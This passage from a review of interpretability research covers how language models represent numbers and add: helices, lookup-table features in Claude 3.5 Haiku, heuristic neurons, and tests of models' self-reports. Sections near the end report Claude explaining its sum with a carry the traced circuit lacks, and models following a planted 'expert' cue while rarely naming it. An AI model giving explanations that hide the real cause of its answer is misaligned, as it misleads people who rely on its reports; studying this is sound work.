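Raw text already contains the peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, so they are easier to explain than how a model comes to store remainders that a simple probe can read. *Convergent Evolution* compares models of about 300 million parameters trained on the same web text, scoring such probes from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect). The probe for the last digit scored 85 on a transformer. On an LSTM, an older kind of network, it scored no better than guessing, although the LSTM had larger peaks.

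The transformer's score depended on how numbers occur in the text. When the researchers replaced the numbers in each passage with a run of numbers from elsewhere, the score fell to 29. When they kept the text but let the model connect only one number at a time with the words around it, the score was 45, and with up to eight numbers it was 77. So a model can learn about last digits both from the words near a number and from other numbers. The score also depended on the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights. The transformer scored 85 with Muon and 72 with the more common AdamW.

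The tokenizer matters most when a model learns from sums alone. With numbers of up to nine digits and at most three digits per token, the task is column addition with columns three digits wide, so each token of the answer is a sum modulo 1000, plus any carry. Training on these sums produced clear circles of period 2, 5 and 10 with both optimizers. When each number and answer fitted into one token, the model did not have to work with remainders, and its representations varied with the optimizer and the random starting point.

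### Other operations and other models

On GPT-J tasks other than addition, the helix did better than the PCA baseline on subtracting 23, but worse on dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0. GPT-J's representations of numbers therefore have some structure that the helix leaves out.

Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, studied whether Gemma 4 12B, a Google model that reads text and images, uses the same code for results across different tasks. They found 22 directions that control the answer in addition and tested them on subtraction, then did the reverse. On average, the transferred directions had 77.3 per cent of the effect of directions found for the task itself. For transfer between text and images of the same operation, the figure was 53.2 per cent, rising to 91.4 per cent after a rotation and a change of scale. Addition and subtraction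 thus largely share a code for results. The researchers tested a late layer, just before the answer, so the experiment doesn't show that the two operations share their calculations.

The role of the circles in controlling the answer also generalises only partly to Gemma 4. In Llama 3.1 8B, the 11 directions most closely aligned with circles recovered 84 per cent of the effect of all the directions that control the answer. In Gemma 4, they recovered only 23 per cent. The circles are visible in both models, but most of the control in Gemma 4 also depends on something else.

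Gemma 4 writes numbers one digit at a time, from the left, so it needs to account for any carry before it writes the tens digit. Juan and colleagues found that it already represents the later digit before writing the earlier one. When they swapped 52 for 57 in directions that barely affect the digit about to be written, the model still wrote 5, and in 77.6 per cent of such swaps the next digit changed as predicted.

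### Counting characters in a line

Language models also represent quantities as curves when the text contains no numerals. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not a picture of the page, so it has to add up their lengths, work out how much room is left on the line and compare that with the length of the next word.

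The running count of characters lies along a helix-like curve in six dimensions of the residual stream. A second curve represents the width of the line. Some attention heads rotate one curve against the other so that they match when a certain number of characters remain. Several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate of the number remaining. When the researchers removed the dimensions that hold the count, predictions became much worse only where a line break was due. When they substituted a different count in those six dimensions, the model changed where it broke the line.

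Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a compromise between giving every count its own dimension, which would take up too much space, and placing the counts on a single straight line, which would not keep nearby counts distinct enough. They compare the features along the curve to place cells, neurons in mouse brains that respond to particular locations. The features for larger counts also respond to wider ranges, as happens when animals perceive numbers.

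Researchers at the technology company T-Tech looked for the same curve in open models. Their paper, *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), reports smooth curves in several Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia models and a much weaker one in GPT-2. They used probes and did not test the curves with interventions. In the three strongest models they measured, the curve completed a turn in about 155 positions, a period that is close to the 150-character line length in the test and has no connection to the decimal system.

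### How alien the circles are

Splitting something into circles is a common mathematical technique, Fourier decomposition, according to *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* by Goodfire, an interpretability company that took part in the months study. Goodfire acknowledges that the circles probably seem "like an alien solution", but also compares them to a residue number system, which stores a number as a set of remainders.

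This reply shows that mathematicians have the tools to describe the method, but it shows less about whether the method is familiar, because Fourier decomposition can describe almost any pattern. That so few circles are enough, at least in GPT-J and Llama, is more informative.

Another reply is that the periods come from human notation. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that decimal digits form a generalised helix, with periods 10, 100 and so on. The best evidence is an experiment in *Convergent Evolution* that varied the base. Models trained on sums in base 10 developed usable remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10, while those trained in base 15 developed them for 3, 5 and 15. Models trained in base 16 developed none. The paper's explanation is that 16, unlike 10 and 15, isn't a product of smaller numbers with no common factor. So the periods depend on human notation and on how the base factorises.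 The period of 100 in GPT-J is weaker evidence, since the researchers chose it partly with decimals in mind.

In the months example, someone who writes dates as numbers may well add 6 to 8, get 14 and subtract 12. Llama's overall method is close to this, closer than turning a dial of twelve months would be. The addition itself is unfamiliar, because the model works out the sum's position on several circles at once, with no separate step for carrying.

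When GPT-J gives a wrong number for a sum, it is ten too low 45.7 per cent of the time and ten too high 27.9 per cent of the time. Kantamneni and Tegmark trace these errors to the final stage, where the logits rise and fall with a period of 10, so that 85 and 105 also get high scores when the answer is 95. An answer that is ten too low can look like a forgotten carry, as when a pupil writes 85 for 36 + 59, but they found that such answers were not significantly linked to sums that need a carry.

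## Approximate and exact paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and how the model explains itself

The work on GPT-J and Llama started from a guess about how models store numbers, whereas Anthropic's two papers of March 2025 used a general tool that splits a model's activity into features without needing a prior theory of how the model adds. Ameisen and colleagues explain the tool, and Lindsey and colleagues use it to study Claude 3.5 Haiku.

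### Replacement models and attribution graphs

Because single neurons are hard to interpret, the researchers trained a substitute for Claude's MLP layers that uses 30 million features instead of neurons. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that MLP layer and all later ones. The training penalised errors in reproducing the original layers' output and also penalised having many features active at once, so only about 235 are active at a typical token. These features and Claude's own attention heads form the replacement model.

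An attribution graph shows how the features influence each other and the answer on a single prompt. For a feature s that connects to a feature t,

influence of s on t = activity of s × strength of the connection

and all the influences on t add up to its total input. The arithmetic is this simple because the researchers hold the attention patterns fixed at their values from Claude's actual run. The graph therefore shows what information moved between tokens, but not why attention moved it. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, for example, the graph traced the answer B to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". It missed the interesting step, in which Claude identified 1945 as correct.

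The substitute also reproduces the MLP layers' output imperfectly, with an error of 21.7 per cent, and the graph includes the missing part as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and the examples they published are among these successes. Because a graph describes the substitute, they test their main claims by changing the activity of features in Claude itself.

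### Tracing 36 + 59

Arithmetic suits this method because researchers can describe a feature completely. Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted when each feature was active at the "=" token. The plots corrected some of their mistakes. From ordinary text alone, they had thought a feature for "6 + 9" was active for any sum ending in 5.

For 36 + 59, the graph contains an approximate path and an exact path, which run in parallel:

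| Stage | Approximate path | Exact path |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | near 36, near 60 | ends in 6, ends in 9 |
| Combination | "near 36 + near 60" | "ends in 6 + ends in 9" |
| Result | sum near 92 | sum ends in 5 |

The labels on the approximate path are rough names for ranges, so they don't add up exactly. There is also a path of intermediate precision. The "near 92" features raise the logits of numbers around 92, and the "ends in 5" features raise those of 5, 15, 25 and so on, so both raise the logit of 95.

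This method doesn't need a carry if the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. Every other number with the same last digit is at least 10 away from the true sum, so it is more than 5 away from the estimate, and the true sum is the closest candidate. For example, if the true sum is 95, an estimate of 92 is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85, so the method gives 95. An estimate of 89 would be off by 6 and closer to 85, so the method would give 85.

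The approximate path doesn't need a carry because it uses the sizes of the full numbers, including their units. If it added only the tens digits, it would get 80, which is too far off to select 95.

### Why there is a lookup table

Ameisen and colleagues use the term "lookup-table features" for the features in the middle row of the table, because each links a particular combination of inputs to a result. Lindsey and colleagues compare those for last digits to the single-digit addition table that many people memorise.

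The network needs some intermediate step like this because of how its features work. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is above a threshold. Suppose a single feature had to detect every sum equal to 5, directly from the two numbers. Let F(a, b) be the amount by which its total exceeds the threshold when the numbers are a and b. Each number makes its own separate contribution to the total, so

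F(1, 4) + F(2, 3) = F(1, 3) + F(2, 4)

Both sides contain the same four contributions. If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right is also positive, and the feature is active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint.

A lookup-table feature avoids the problem by covering one combination. For example, one activates only when the "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" features are both active. At a later layer, "ends in 5" features take input from the lookup-table features for 6 + 9, 7 + 8 and other pairs. Ameisen and colleagues found these connections in the weights between features across the whole set of sums, so the pattern isn't limited to 36 + 59. The proof of the constraint doesn't apply to Llama's gated neurons, however, because they multiply as well as add.

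### Interventions on Claude

The researchers tested the graph by setting groups of features to the negative of their normal values, which is a stronger change than switching them off. Doing this to the "ends in 6" features weakened the later features on the exact path but left the estimate near 92 mostly intact, and Claude confidently answered 98. Suppressing the features for the approximate sizes of the two numbers weakened the approximate path and didn't affect the exact path. These results are good evidence that the paths are separate.

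The particular wrong answers are harder to explain. An answer of 98 looks as if Claude had added 9 to 9, since 18 ends in 8. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should make it add 6 to 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise taking such numerology "with a grain of salt". Describing Claude as picking the number closest to its estimate is also an idealisation, because the closest number to 92 that ends in 8 is 88, not 98. More precise features for the size of the sum probably helped keep the answer in the nineties.

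These tests are coarse because the researchers changed whole groups of features at once. They also usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. Their graphs predict the effects of a change reasonably well a few layers later, but much worse many layers later.

### The same feature in journal citations

The feature for 6 + 9 is also active in text that contains no written sum. In one table of astronomical measurements, it is active where a period of about 39 minutes starts at minute 6, so the next number should end in 5. It is active in academic citations too. The journal *Polymer* published its first volume in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Claude predicts the year in a citation of that volume, the graph contains the same addition features, along with features for when the journal began.

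Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "6 + 9" features in this citation with "9 + 9" features, and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This result is more convincing than the 98 and 91 above, because the new last digit is the one expected from the lookup table. The result also makes it unlikely that Claude had simply memorised answers to sums written with a plus sign. The researchers don't know how Claude recognises that a citation calls for addition.

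### A bag of heuristics

The idea that language models add by combining partial clues is older than the Claude result. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied individual neurons in two Llama 3 models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for most of Llama 3 8B's arithmetic, and they matched 91 per cent of these neurons to a simple rule. For example, one neuron is active for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, so it makes 158 a more likely answer to 226 − 68. They call the collection a "bag of heuristics" and argue that it is neither an algorithm nor a memorised list of answers.

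To test this, Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on the sums covered by that rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, and fell less on other sums. The drop was only partial because several rules support each answer. The sums the model got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than those it got right, although the researchers had expected it to fail where too few rules applied. On the sums it got wrong, the neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer.

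Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether the same neurons handle arithmetic written as symbols, word problems and Python code. In three Llama 3 models, they found a core set of neurons that mattered in all three formats. When a model got a calculation right in one format and wrong in another, they copied the activity of these shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97 per cent of failed additions and subtractions, while copying random neurons corrected almost none.

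This shows that the formats share a way of representing results, but it is weaker evidence of a shared method. The copied activity came from late layers of a run that reached the right answer, so the patch may have supplied the answer instead of repairing the calculation. The neurons' roles also varied between formats. For addition, only 53.9 per cent of the shared neurons matched exactly the same types of rule in all three.

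### Heuristics and the Clock algorithm

Heuristics and circles largely describe the same computation at different levels. On a circle of period 10, every number ending in 5 is at 180 degrees, so a feature active only near that angle detects numbers ending in 5. Similarly, numbers near 92 lie on an arc of the circle of period 100. Ameisen and colleagues regard their features as high- and low-precision versions of the Clock method that Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed for GPT-J. Nikankin and colleagues accept that Fourier features play a role, but consider them only part of a more complex mechanism.

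Some of Claude's features don't fit a Fourier description. There are features for numbers that start with 9 or with 95, and such numbers don't recur at regular intervals. For instance, the numbers up to 999 that start with 95 are 95 and 950 to 959. Ameisen and colleagues describe another such feature as promoting "simple numbers". It promotes small numbers, multiples of 100 and a few others such as 360.

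The two accounts differ most on how the numbers are combined. The Clock algorithm uses one formula for every pair of digits, whereas a lookup table has separate entries for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. The Claude experiments point to a table, but the tool may make the computation look more like a table than it is. The tool is trained to keep few features active, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that such tools often split one general feature into many specific ones. In the line-break study of the same model, features for different character counts lay along a single smooth curve. The entries in the addition table could also be pieces of a smoother computation.

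Other papers break arithmetic down differently. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that separate groups of neurons produce each digit of the answer in parallel, even when the whole number is one token. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) describes carrying as a continuous quantity that the model rounds, with some noise, instead of a yes-or-no step. This fits well with Claude's approximate path, whose estimate already includes the effect of a carry.

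### How Claude explained its answer

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for a one-word answer to 36 + 59, and it said 95. They then asked it to explain briefly how it got that. Claude replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens to get 9. When they traced the 95 in this conversation, they found the same set of features as before.

Anthropic's explanation is that Claude learned to add and to explain addition through different processes. It learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations in its training text, which describe the method taught in school. No text described the internal steps that training was building. Anthropic says the model had to learn to do the sums "in its head" directly, "without any such hints".

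The explanation is partly right, since Claude does combine 6 and 9. However, the researchers did not find a carry or evidence that Claude works from units to tens. The graph is incomplete, so a carry could exist somewhere, but the two paths account for the answer without one. This is also a single exchange with one model, so it can't show how often such explanations are wrong.

### Systematic tests of self-reports

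Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, tested how four models explained their answers to 2,116 multiple-choice questions after adding a sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. With this sentence added, three models gave that answer more often, by 64 to 68 percentage points. But when asked to explain their answers, three of the four models mentioned the expert in at most 1.8 per cent of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4 per cent.

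So the explanations usually left out a known cause. But a model could draw on the cue while writing its explanation and still not mention it. Eftekharizadeh looked for signs of this inside the models and found several promising ones, but only one result, in one model, passed a stricter control, and it has other possible explanations. The paper leaves open whether the models have access to the real cause.

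A more direct test is to change something inside a model and ask whether it noticed. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers inserted the activity for a concept, and Claude models sometimes reported it. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added a condition in which only the prompt pushed the model towards the concept. Four open-weight models often mistook this for an internal change. These models may therefore notice something unusual without being able to tell whether it happened inside them.

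*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) reports more than 78,000 measurements on eight open-weight models. When asked whether their computation had been altered, the models did no better than chance, scoring 0.5007 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In two of the models, a simple probe could detect the change with 75 to 95.8 per cent accuracy, so the information was present but not linked to what the models said. A model that Ferrara had fine-tuned to report such changes was right in all 200 test trials.

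Other work suggests that training can supply such a link. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, fine-tuned models to describe the internal features of Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 8B itself learned to describe them better than the much larger Llama 3.1 70B did. There is also some evidence of self-knowledge without special training. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found that leading models predict their own behaviour better than other models can predict it. But a model could predict that it will answer 95 without knowing how it computes that answer. None of these experiments checked a model's account of its arithmetic against a traced circuit, as the Claude example did.

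### How people add, and how they say they add

People also seem to have partly separate systems for estimating and for calculating exactly. The classic evidence comes from Dehaene, Spelke and colleagues (1999), in *Sources of Mathematical Thinking*. *Dynamic social power modulates neural basis of math calculation* reports that, in their training experiment, practice on exact sums made people faster only at those sums, while practice at estimating also made them faster at new ones. *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition* reports that, in brain imaging, parietal and frontal areas were more active during estimation, while exact calculation relied more on other areas, including a left frontal region.

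Many researchers have linked exact arithmetic to language, but *Cognitive and Neural Differences in Exact and Approximate Arithmetic* found no such link for sums with several digits. It suggests that earlier studies often used single-digit sums, which people can recall as verbal facts. Such facts are the closest human counterpart to Claude's entry for 6 + 9. But the paper's experiments compared estimation and exact calculation as separate tasks, so they don't show that people do both for the same sum and combine the results, as Claude does when it adds 36 and 59.

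People's explanations can also be wrong. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported experiments in which, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts it, participants "confidently gave reasons for their choices that demonstrably were not the causes". *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) suggests that people and language models may both give step-by-step accounts of processes that run in parallel, but calls this analogy speculative. One difference is that people learn column addition as a procedure, so someone who reports carrying the 1 may have done it.

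Even for the simplest sums, it's unclear how far to trust people's reports of how they solved them. In *Give or Take*, adults said they solved 63 per cent of additions by remembering the answer and 24 per cent by counting. *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory* (Thevenot and Barrouillet, 2020) defends the view that adults may instead solve small sums by counting very quickly and automatically. If so, some people who say they remembered that 3 + 2 is 5 may have counted without noticing. Ferrara points out that an experimenter can't set a specific representation in someone's brain and then ask about it, so psychologists can't settle this as directly as they could in a language model.
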